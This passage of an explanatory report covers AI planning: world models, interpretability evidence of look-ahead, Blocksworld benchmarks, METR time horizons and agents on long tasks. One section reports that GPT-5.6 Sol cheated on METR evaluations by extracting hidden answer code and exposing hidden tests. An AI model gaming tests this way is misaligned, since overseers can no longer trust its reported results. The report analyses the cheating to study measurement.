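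The world model was good but had a short memory. A person playing inside it could complete 14 of 16 tasks, including building a wall and rowing a boat. However, the model could take only the last 9.6 seconds into account, and items in the player's inventory sometimes changed for no reason.

### Whether networks look ahead without writing anything down

MuZero still played Atari well with only one simulation per move, which amounts to no search. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that its network had absorbed the benefits of searching. The network might have learned good responses to each kind of position, or it might look ahead internally. Reading information out of a network can't show which, because a network may contain information it never uses. Researchers therefore change something inside the network and observe whether its behaviour changes as either explanation predicts.

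In 2024, Jenner and colleagues studied the neural network of the chess program Leela Chess Zero with the program's search turned off. In selected puzzles, they replaced the network's internal activity for the square where its second move should land. This made the network much less likely to find the right first move. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) cites the study as evidence of learned look-ahead. The experiment shows that a later move influences the present choice, but not whether the network compares several lines of play, as a tree search does, or only follows the most obvious one.

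In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The agent had no built-in search or world model, but the researchers could predict from its internal activity which way it would later push the boxes. This plan formed over several rounds of computation. When the researchers changed the activity to represent a different route, the agent often followed it. This is stronger evidence of planning than the chess result because it concerns whole routes. But it comes from a small network with an unusual design that repeats its computation at every step, so it may not apply to language models.

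The best-known evidence that language models plan comes from rhymes. In a 2025 study published on its Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku continues the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found activity representing "rabbit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed this activity, the model ended the line with "habit" and also changed the words before it, since "like a" no longer fitted. They then added the activity for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the added word 70% of the time.

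The first intervention shows that the model had chosen the final word of this couplet in advance and fitted the line to it. The second shows that the model can adapt to a word supplied from outside, but not how often it chooses one in advance by itself. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) also points out that the evidence comes from a few examples in a closed model, so outsiders can't reproduce it.

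Researchers tested 23 open models with between 1 billion and 32 billion weights. To steer a model from one rhyme to another, they calculated the average difference in its activity between the two rhymes and added that difference to its activity at the end of the first line. The rhyme usually changed, and so did the words leading up to it. For example, "where true joy will sing" became "bathed in a golden light". In a second test, without steering, they gave the models only the second line with its last word missing. The models filled in a word with the intended rhyme more often than expected by chance, which suggests that the earlier words had been chosen to lead up to it. The subject of the poem could explain part of this, however, because a line about the evening makes "night" likely regardless of rhyme.

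Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, reached a more cautious conclusion. They count a model as planning only if its internal representation of a future word both causes the model to write that word and shapes the preceding text to fit it. For example, a model that is about to call someone "an accountant" has to choose "an" before it writes the noun. Of the models they examined in detail, only the largest, with 14 billion weights, chose correctly most of the time, and suppressing its activity for "accountant" made "an" less likely. When writing couplets, the models often represented a rhyming word in advance, but even the larger ones seldom shaped the line to fit it.

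Both studies included Qwen3 models, so the choice of models does not fully explain their disagreement. Maar and colleagues look for any shift towards a group of rhyming words, while Hanna and Ameisen trace the effect of one particular word. Where the intervention takes place also matters. Ma and Rui swapped internal activity between poems at two places, the last word of the first line and the line break after it. In Gemma-3-27B, a swap at the line break produced the other poem's rhyme in up to 63% of cases. In the largest Qwen3 and Llama models they tested, the same swap had almost no effect, although the future rhyme could be clearly read from the activity there. Those models still relied on the last word of the first line.

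A swap at the last word is weaker evidence of planning, because it resembles changing the word to be rhymed with, and a model that waited until the end of the line to find a rhyme would react the same way. The result for Gemma rules out this explanation but rests on five pairs of poems. On present evidence, some language models prepare a word several words ahead, but none of these experiments shows a model considering a series of actions and their consequences, as the office move requires.

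### Whether planning needs a model learned from the senses

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who worked on V-JEPA 2, thinks language models are the wrong foundation for planning. He argues that a planner has to predict the effects of its actions, and that people seem to learn much of this by observing the world, long before anyone explains it to them. Text leaves out most of this knowledge; a written description of picking up a cup, for example, rarely mentions how far to open the hand.

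Predicting video in full detail would be wasteful because much of the detail, such as every leaf on a tree in Assran and colleagues' example, is both unpredictable and irrelevant. LeCun proposed an architecture called JEPA to avoid this, and V-JEPA 2 is an example of it. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), such a model learns which aspects of the future are predictable and relevant instead of reconstructing everything. A planner can then search through these simpler predictions.

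The robot results support parts of this case. When Assran and colleagues planned with Cosmos, a model that generates video, each action took 4 minutes, compared with 16 seconds with their own model, and the robot never moved an object to its destination. This is one comparison, made by the developers of the better-performing model, which also had ten times as many samples to choose from. Dreamer 4 supports the idea that a model can learn a great deal from watching. It trained on 2,541 hours of video, and with the player's actions for only 100 of those hours, it predicted the effects of actions more than 80% as well as it did with the actions for all of them. But it learned to represent images by reconstructing them, so avoiding reconstruction is evidently not essential.

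The main reply to LeCun is that a world model can also consist of text or code. A language model can write down which actions are possible, what each requires and what it changes, and a search program can use the result. Kambhampati and colleagues recommend this approach, although they deny that language models can plan. They also note that language models can help write simulators, as a system called Voyager seems to have done in Minecraft. More recently, GPT-6 Astra wrote symbolic notes about the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. There is also some evidence that a language-like model can form a world model internally. Researchers cited by Ma and Rui found a representation of the board inside transformers trained on Othello, and could change the models' behaviour by editing it.

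Such written models are only as accurate as the knowledge used to write them. Kambhampati and colleagues call them approximate and want human experts to correct them before anyone relies on them. An error in a robot's model of physics may show up in the next camera image, but a wrong notice period in a written model may go unnoticed until a bill arrives.

The strength of LeCun's argument depends on the kind of planning. It is convincing for gripping a cup, because the relevant facts are hard to put into words. Most of the facts that matter in the office move are already in words, and video would not reveal the notice period in the cleaning contract. When the lift breaks down, someone needs both physical and verbal knowledge to judge whether a desk will fit round the stairwell and whether the movers' contract covers the extra work. Assran and colleagues themselves propose connecting their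 world model to a language model, so that people can describe a goal instead of photographing it.

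## How well language models solve planning problems

Researchers often test planning with artificial problems whose rules fit on a page. One of the most popular is Blocks World, a block-stacking puzzle. A program can check every step of a model's answer to these problems, so people don't have to judge a plan by whether it sounds sensible.

### A problem with four blocks

Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022), in *PlanBench*, a set of planning tests for language models, give an example with four blocks. The red block is on the blue one, and the yellow block is on the orange one. Blue and orange are on the table, and the hand that moves the blocks is empty. The goal is to have orange on top of red. There are four legal actions:

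- Pick up a block from the table, if the hand is empty and nothing is on the block.
- Unstack a block from another one, under the same conditions.
- Put down the block in the hand on the table.
- Stack the block in the hand on another block, if nothing is on that one.

The shortest plan has four steps. The last column shows the same plan with red, orange and yellow renamed A, C and D.

| Step | Action | Why it is legal | Renamed action |
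|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack yellow from orange | The hand is empty and nothing is on yellow | Feast (D, C) |
| 2 | Put down yellow | The hand holds yellow | Succumb (D) |
| 3 | Pick up orange | The hand is empty and nothing is on orange any more | Attack (C) |
| 4 | Stack orange on red | The hand holds orange and nothing is on red | Overcome (C, A) |

The shortest plan takes four actions. The last action must stack orange on red, so the hand has to pick up orange first. Before that, it has to take yellow off orange and release it, which takes two more actions. GPT-4's plan was valid but used six actions because it also took red off blue and put it on the table.

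The odd words in the last column come from a version called Mystery Blocksworld. Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) used it in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* to test whether models plan from the stated rules or rely on what they know about blocks. It also renames the conditions, so "the hand is empty" might become "harmony".

A classical planner, which is a program that searches for a plan using formal rules, should not be affected. It only compares symbols to see whether an action's preconditions are among the facts of the current state. Let f be the renaming, T the original rules and T′ the renamed ones. For every state s and action a,

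T′(f(s), f(a)) = f(T(s, a))

Renaming the terms in a planning problem doesn't change how it works, so a plan succeeds in one version exactly when its translation succeeds in the other. A language model may do worse on the renamed version because the new names remove helpful associations, such as the idea that people put down what they have picked up. People would probably find it harder too. A lower score therefore shows that a model doesn't plan purely from the rules, but doesn't prove that it can't plan.

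### From GPT-4 to o1

The standard PlanBench set has 600 problems with three to five blocks and shortest plans of 2 to 16 steps. The table shows the percentage of valid plans when models received the rules but no worked example. The figures for o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's first reasoning model, come from Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*

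| Model | Ordinary names | Misleading words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | 35% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.6% | 0.8% | – |
| o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% | 37.3% |

The models before o1 failed almost completely once the names changed. In another experiment, GPT-4 received a key for translating the misleading words back into ordinary ones, and still solved only 10% of the problems. It rarely managed to translate a problem, solve the familiar version and translate the answer back. More training on similar problems didn't help much either, as GPT-3 solved about 20% of the 600 problems after training on 1,000 others with their solutions.

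People did much better than GPT-4 at finding the lowest-cost plan. An earlier paper, also titled *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), reports a preliminary figure of 70% for people, while GPT-4 scored 33% on that task in PlanBench.

o1-preview was a large advance, especially on renamed problems, but its success depended on their size. On 110 problems with 6 to 20 blocks and shortest plans of 20 to 40 steps, it solved only 23.6%, mostly those that needed fewer than 28 steps. It also had trouble recognising impossible goals. The researchers added a contradictory condition to 100 problems, and o1-preview identified 27 of them as unsolvable. For 54 it wrote out a complete plan that could not work. With random strings for names, it made the opposite mistake too and called 11.5% of the solvable problems impossible.

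Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved all 600 standard problems on a personal computer in about a quarter of a second each. o1-preview took about 40 seconds per problem and cost $42 per hundred.

The pattern also appeared in Logistics, a puzzle about delivering packages by truck and plane. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) reports that o1-preview solved 94% of 200 problems with ordinary names and 52% with new names.

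### Newer models against classical planners

Five blocks are too few to challenge later models. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp used much larger problems in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), and added Gemini 3.1 Pro to their comparison in 2026. They generated 45 new problems in each of eight areas from the 2023 International Planning Competition, a contest for planning programs. One area involves serving sandwiches to children with allergies, and another involves directing an elevator. The Blocks World problems had up to 477 blocks, and some plans needed more than 1,000 steps.

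Each model had one attempt per problem and no tools, and a separate program checked its plan. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 GB of memory per problem. A valid plan of any length counted as a solution.

| System | Type | Solved out of 360 | Solved after renaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Language model | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | Language model | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning model | 157 | 93 |
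| GPT-5 | Reasoning model | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Reasoning model | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Reasoning model | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA | Classical planner | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar | Classical planner | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu | Classical planner | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 11 more problems than the best classical planner when the problems used ordinary names, and 3 fewer when they used random strings. These differences are too small to establish which is better overall. Someone who knew in advance which of the three classical planners was best in each area would have solved 253 problems by using that planner. But the results refute the earlier view that language models can't solve such problems by themselves. GPT-5 wrote a valid plan of 1,729 steps for an elevator problem.

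Results differ between areas more than the totals show. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of 45 problems about serving food to children, while the best classical planner solved 31. On problems about planetary rovers, Gemini solved 16 and the best planner solved 34. Corrêa and colleagues observe that the models do best where the same pattern of actions repeats.

The models' written reasoning also shows that renaming can fail to disguise a problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised Blocks World and three other areas from the structure of the rules alone, so it may have drawn on similar problems from its training. It never recognised the remaining four areas, yet it solved only seven fewer problems there in total after renaming. Familiarity therefore can't explain most of its success. However, it wrote many more reasoning tokens when the names were meaningless, so meaningful names had been saving it work.

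Two later studies found that renaming can make language models plan less well. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, renamed more and more of the conditions in Blocks World. One model's share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with ordinary names to 40.0% when every condition was renamed, mainly because it produced more illegal or malformed actions. Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, found that names chosen to mislead a model could cut planning success by more than 70%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's good result with random strings may therefore not carry over to deliberately confusing names.

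### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), a much more pessimistic study of reasoning models. It used four puzzles that get harder as pieces are added.

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n discs from the first of three pegs to the third, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 |
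| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers in a row with one empty space | (n + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Take n actors and their agents across a river without leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there too | 11 for three pairs and a boat for two |
| Blocks World | Rearrange n blocks | Depends on the arrangement |

The formula for the Tower of Hanoi follows from the position of the largest disc. It can move to the third peg only when all the smaller discs are on the second one. If H(n) is the fewest moves for n discs, getting the smaller ones there takes H(n − 1) moves. The largest disc then takes one move, and putting the others back on top takes another H(n − 1):

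H(n) = 2H(n − 1) + 1

Since H(1) = 1, the sequence runs 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, or 2ⁿ − 1. Ten discs need 1,023 moves.

Shojaee and colleagues tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on puzzles of increasing size. These models did better than ordinary language models on puzzles of medium difficulty, but beyond a certain size, accuracy fell to almost zero for all of them. In the Tower of Hanoi, the drop began at seven or eight discs. As puzzles approached that size, the models also wrote fewer reasoning tokens, although they had room for more. Giving them the solution method in the prompt didn't help. The researchers concluded that these models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise.

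Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the models' failures on the design of the experiments. His clearest objection is that the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three people have no solution. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed those puzzles from their study, but point out that the models were already failing with three pairs.

That failure does not extend to all reasoning models. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable versions of the puzzle. The model had little difficulty with two or three pairs and a boat for two, or with 100 pairs and a boat for four. The 100-pair puzzle is easier than it sounds because no actor has to be separated from their agent. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and this repeats until everyone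 is across after 197 trips. Four or five pairs with a boat for three were much harder. That boat has room for only one complete pair, so some pairs have to split up, and the solver has to work out who can safely travel with whom.

Lawsen also argued, less convincingly, that the models failed at the Tower of Hanoi because the list of moves was too long to write out. At his own estimate of 10 tokens per move, 12 discs take about 41,000 tokens. The models were allowed 64,000, yet most collapsed before nine discs. He suggested that they stopped early to keep their answers from getting too long, and cited one model's output that gave this reason. But Shojaee and colleagues reported that with eight discs, the first illegal move typically came at around move 40 of 255, which stopping early would not explain.

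Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested whether the length of the answer explains the failures by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. It still began to fail at around eight discs. Two copies of the model working together struggled with only four, often moving discs back and forth without reaching the goal. This test is imperfect because the model has to work out how to continue from an unfamiliar position each time, but the length of the answer still can't be the whole explanation.

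When Lawsen asked for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs, the models were nearly always right, though he ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are well known and probably appear in the training data. That is a good reason not to count the programs as evidence of planning, but they still suggest that the models knew the method and failed at carrying out hundreds of exact steps, where small errors can build up.

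Lawsen also correctly pointed out that the Blocks World instructions required the fewest possible moves, while the checker accepted any valid solution. Models that followed the instructions were therefore attempting a harder task than the one they were scored on.

Later results on Blocks World weaken Apple's broader conclusion. DeepSeek-R1 collapsed at 30 blocks in the Apple study, but Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34 of the 45 problems by Corrêa and colleagues, which ranged from 5 to 477 blocks. The two studies worded the task differently, but a difference this large suggests that the collapse reflected the models of early 2025 more than a permanent limit on reasoning models. The Blocks World results provide little evidence about the Tower of Hanoi, where even the shortest solution doubles in length with each added disc.

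### Travel plans and timetables

Puzzles leave out most of what makes everyday plans difficult, such as opening hours, budgets and other people's preferences. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* uses benchmarks that include TravelPlanner, in which a model must produce an itinerary of three to seven days from data on flights, accommodation and restaurants, and Natural Plan, which covers trips, calendars and meetings.

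Valmeekam and colleagues regard these tests as measuring scheduling more than planning. In scheduling, the jobs are largely known and the difficulty is fitting them into the available time and resources, whereas planning also requires working out which actions are needed. For example, finding a day for the movers and the electrician is scheduling, but deciding to use a mobile connection until the internet line is ready is planning, because nobody had listed that as a job.

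Planning is theoretically harder than timetabling in the worst case, because a proposed timetable is quick to check, while a plan can be exponentially longer than the description of the problem, as in the Tower of Hanoi. In practice, language models have done badly at planning travel, including the small GPT-5 model that failed every group-trip task in MemoryArena.

This result is not directly comparable with GPT-5's 205 solved puzzles, because the model was smaller and had to remember other travellers' choices from earlier sessions. But it is a good reason not to assume that a model that can stack hundreds of blocks can also organise a group holiday.

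### What a high score shows

A high score on the problems by Corrêa and colleagues shows that a model can often find a valid sequence of actions when it has a complete and accurate description of the rules. Language models almost entirely lacked this ability in 2023.

A high score on these puzzles doesn't show that a model could work out the rules for itself, because the prompt lists every action with its preconditions and effects. Valmeekam and colleagues thought language models' broad knowledge made them better at working out the rules than at putting known actions in order. But an office move comes with no list of rules, and a model can't tell from general knowledge that a particular building allows deliveries only before eight in the morning.

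The scores also don't show that the plans are short. In Blocks World, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks from scratch, much as GPT-4 did in the four-block example. This always works and takes at most four actions per block, so it requires very little search, but it can use more moves than necessary. In the office move, the equivalent would be sending all the furniture to a warehouse before delivering it.

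Corrêa and colleagues acknowledge that classical planners still have a decisive advantage at finding the shortest plan. Some can also guarantee that their plan is the shortest, which a language model can't do by itself. A checker can quickly confirm that a plan reaches its goal, but confirming that no shorter plan exists would require ruling out every alternative.

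## Carrying out long tasks

An agent can have a correct plan for the office move and still fail to carry it out. It might copy the wrong date into the email to the electrician, or reserve the lift in the old building instead of the new one. Each slip is unlikely, but a three-week job has many steps where one could happen.

### How errors build up

If each step of a job succeeds independently with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the job, the probability of completing n steps is pⁿ. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right therefore completes a 100-step job only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰).

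The number of steps at which the success rate falls to s is

n = ln s / ln p

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error, and raising its accuracy to 99.9% extends that to 693 steps. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out that such a gain would look trivial on a test of short questions, yet it makes the agent useful for jobs ten times as long.

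The rule no longer holds if the agent can repair its mistakes. If it detects and fixes a share r of them before they do any damage, the probability of success becomes

[1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)]ⁿ

With p = 0.99 and r = 0.9, the agent completes 100 steps about 90% of the time. If it catches every mistake and can always try again, a longer job is no more likely to fail than a short one. Completing 100 steps then takes about 101 attempts on average. In the office move, the electrician's confirmation would reveal the wrong date in time to change it. Some mistakes can't be undone, however, such as letting the movers throw away the wrong filing cabinet.

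### Testing execution with the plan supplied

When an agent fails at a long job, the cause may be its plan, its knowledge or its execution. Sinha and colleagues isolated execution by supplying the other two. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number from −99 to 99 to common five-letter words. On each turn, the model was given a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. If the first word is "apple" (40) and the second is "chair" (−15), the correct answers are 40 and then 25.

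All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have had about a 50% chance of reaching turn 69, so its accuracy must have fallen along the way.

Part of the fall came from the growing length of the text, as in the experiments by Du and colleagues. Sinha and colleagues found another cause, which they call self-conditioning. A model becomes more likely to make mistakes when its context window contains its own earlier mistakes. They tested this by varying the share of wrong answers in the record of previous turns and measuring accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct record, models with more than 200 billion weights were still almost perfect. Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose, and being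 larger did not prevent this. A possible reason is that models learn to continue text in the most likely way, and another error is a likely continuation after a series of errors.

Qwen3's reasoning models did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have helped by rewarding correct answers instead of likely continuations. Alternatively, the models may have worked on each turn afresh because their reasoning from earlier turns had been removed. Deleting the history also reduced self-conditioning in ordinary models, which supports this second explanation. If it is right, keeping the earlier reasoning could bring the problem back, although doing so helped GPT-5.6 Sol in ARC-AGI-3.

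Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a model could add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3 could add no more than six without writing out intermediate steps, while its reasoning counterpart, R1, could add over 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. Addition is an easy case because a model can add the numbers in any order, whereas the steps of an office move depend on one another.

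Poor execution is also how Sinha and colleagues explain the failures in Apple's puzzle study.

### A million steps without a mistake

The Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved it perfectly with GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning training. Their system, MAKER, divides the puzzle into single moves and handles each one as follows:

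1. A fresh call to the model receives the general strategy, the current position of the discs and the previous move.
2. The model returns the next move and the position it leads to.
3. The system discards the answer if it is longer than 750 tokens or has the wrong format.
4. It repeats the call until one answer is three votes ahead of every other, then passes the new position on to the next step.

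In the worst case, all the wrong votes agree with one another. The correct answer then wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

where p is the model's accuracy on a single move and k is the required lead. The table shows what this means for the whole puzzle if the model gets one move in a thousand wrong.

| Required lead | Chance of choosing a wrong move at each step | Chance of a perfect solution |
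|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 1 in 1,000 | Practically zero |
| 2 votes | About 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 votes | About 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

Voting fails if the model keeps making the same mistake. In two trial runs over the same 10,000 moves, GPT-4.1 mini got no move wrong in both. Discarding overlong and malformed answers also helped, because repeated mistakes were more common among them. Even so, one of the million steps needed 18 rounds of voting.

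Voting also depends on splitting the task, because two answers will often match exactly on a single move but rarely on a list of a thousand. When Sinha and colleagues let models vote on the total of a long sum, it hardly helped. Starting each step afresh also keeps earlier errors from building up in the context window, as *LEAD* (2026) describes for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping.

The experiment shows that an unreliable model can be part of a very reliable system. But people supplied the strategy and decided what counted as a step, and every step had one correct answer. An office move isn't already divided into such steps. If an outdated note lists Mill Road as the destination for the desks, every copy of the model that reads it may vote for Mill Road.

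### METR's time horizon

It is hard to count the steps in practical work such as fixing a program. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, therefore measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's time horizon as the task length at which the agent should succeed at a stated rate. METR calculates it in five steps:

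1. It collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score. The suite it introduced in January 2026 has 228.
2. Professionals with about five years of experience on average attempt the tasks. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of two and eight hours give four hours. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
3. The agent attempts each task six times.
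4. METR fits a logistic curve, which falls from near 100% for very short tasks towards zero for very long ones.
5. It reads off the task lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, the curve uses the logarithm of task length, so going from one hour to two counts as much as going from eight to 16. It can be written as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. At t = h, the formula gives one half. For 80%, it gives t = h × 0.25^(1/β). With h = 12 hours and β = 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 71 minutes.

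These numbers are close to those for Claude Opus 4.6. The table gives values from METR's data file as of 6 October 2026, as reported by Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes | 10.3 |
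| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours | 5.6 |

A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish them much faster. It doesn't cover every 12-hour job. METR's tasks are self-contained, so their times are closer to those of a new contractor than to those of an employee who knows the project.

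The 50% horizons in the table are about four to ten times the 80% horizons. If every minute of work carried the same risk of failure, the ratio would be ln 0.5 / ln 0.8 ≈ 3.1. The ratios are likely higher because tasks of equal length differ greatly in difficulty for an agent. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

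### The trend and its limits

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. With the larger suite, METR (2026) calculated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. METR corrected an error in its statistical model in March 2026, and Metavert gives the corrected doubling time since 2023 as 129 days, with an interval of 104 to 158 days.

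The growth rate is more certain than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, reports that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tested. But counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A steady doubling time also doesn't imply equal progress at every stage. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reports that tasks that take people two minutes are about as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

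The older suite also has too few long tasks to measure the newest models well. Only 31 take people eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for five of those. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable, which rules out the figure for Claude Mythos Preview. The highest usable value in the table is therefore 12 hours, for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from about five hours to 61 hours.

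On 20 November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse where success depends on judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

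Performance on everyday work may also be growing more slowly than the benchmark implies. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites internal OpenAI data showing that the 80% horizon on real tasks grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasts based on METR's trend predicted. This gap is a reason not to apply a horizon measured on self-contained programming tasks to work that depends on colleagues and unwritten knowledge. It doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly, because companies' internal tasks differ from METR's.

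### Three readings for one model

In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it submitted intermediate work containing code that exposed the hidden tests. The model's estimated time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR counts these runs.

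| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard the runs | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | – |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Discarding the runs with cheating leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most, and the upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work. Counting cheating as success measures the ability to exploit a flawed test, and gives a value far outside the suite's reliable range. The figures of 11.3 and 71 hours also depend on METR having detected the cheating.

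METR concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of its competitors. Other models have had the same problem. Metavert cites an earlier METR report in which reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

### Long jobs without a fixed answer

In Vending-Bench, a simulation that Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson published in 2025, an agent runs a vending machine and has to order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee. Each decision is simple, but one run can take more than 20 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that went badly wrong, for example after it misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order. Some got stuck in irrelevant loops and rarely recovered.

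These breakdowns had no clear connection with when the context window filled up, so Backlund and Petersson doubted that limited memory was the cause. This finding rules out only one kind of memory problem, since a model can also fail to use an order that is still in its window. The results are from early 2025, so they are weak evidence of how often current models break down.

Research is harder still, because the agent also has to decide what would count as a good result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was about the personas of language models, and the other was about how to detect when a model for tables is receiving data unlike its training data. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000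 for its own computation, and additional processors for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers.

The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. Nine of the 11 study contributors who answered had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The original authors found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own.

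But they rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had tested their best ideas on small or artificial datasets and given them up too soon. In the personas project, the agent had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on an approach after five. In the other project, the agent dismissed six approaches within 14 hours and then argued that no solution of this kind existed. Co-author Viet Nguyen called this "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

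The agents consulted AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as the human experts, and the agents' own review tool never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. They also used less than half of their computation budget and exceeded the page limit. Kirgis and colleagues attribute some of the ignored instructions to information lost during compaction.

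A second system, GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, failed at the tables question in much the same way, except that it used up its whole budget in just over two days. A fault in one harness is therefore a less likely explanation. But two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Some of the lead researchers also disclose that they were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. Newer models may do better, but the pattern matches METR's November finding that models' judgement lags behind their coding.

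These projects also show why the difference between detecting a mistake and repairing it matters. The reviews detected the main problems, so r was low because of what the agents did afterwards. Repairing a wrong email takes one more email, but repairing a poor research design can mean discarding several days of work.

### What accounts for the growth

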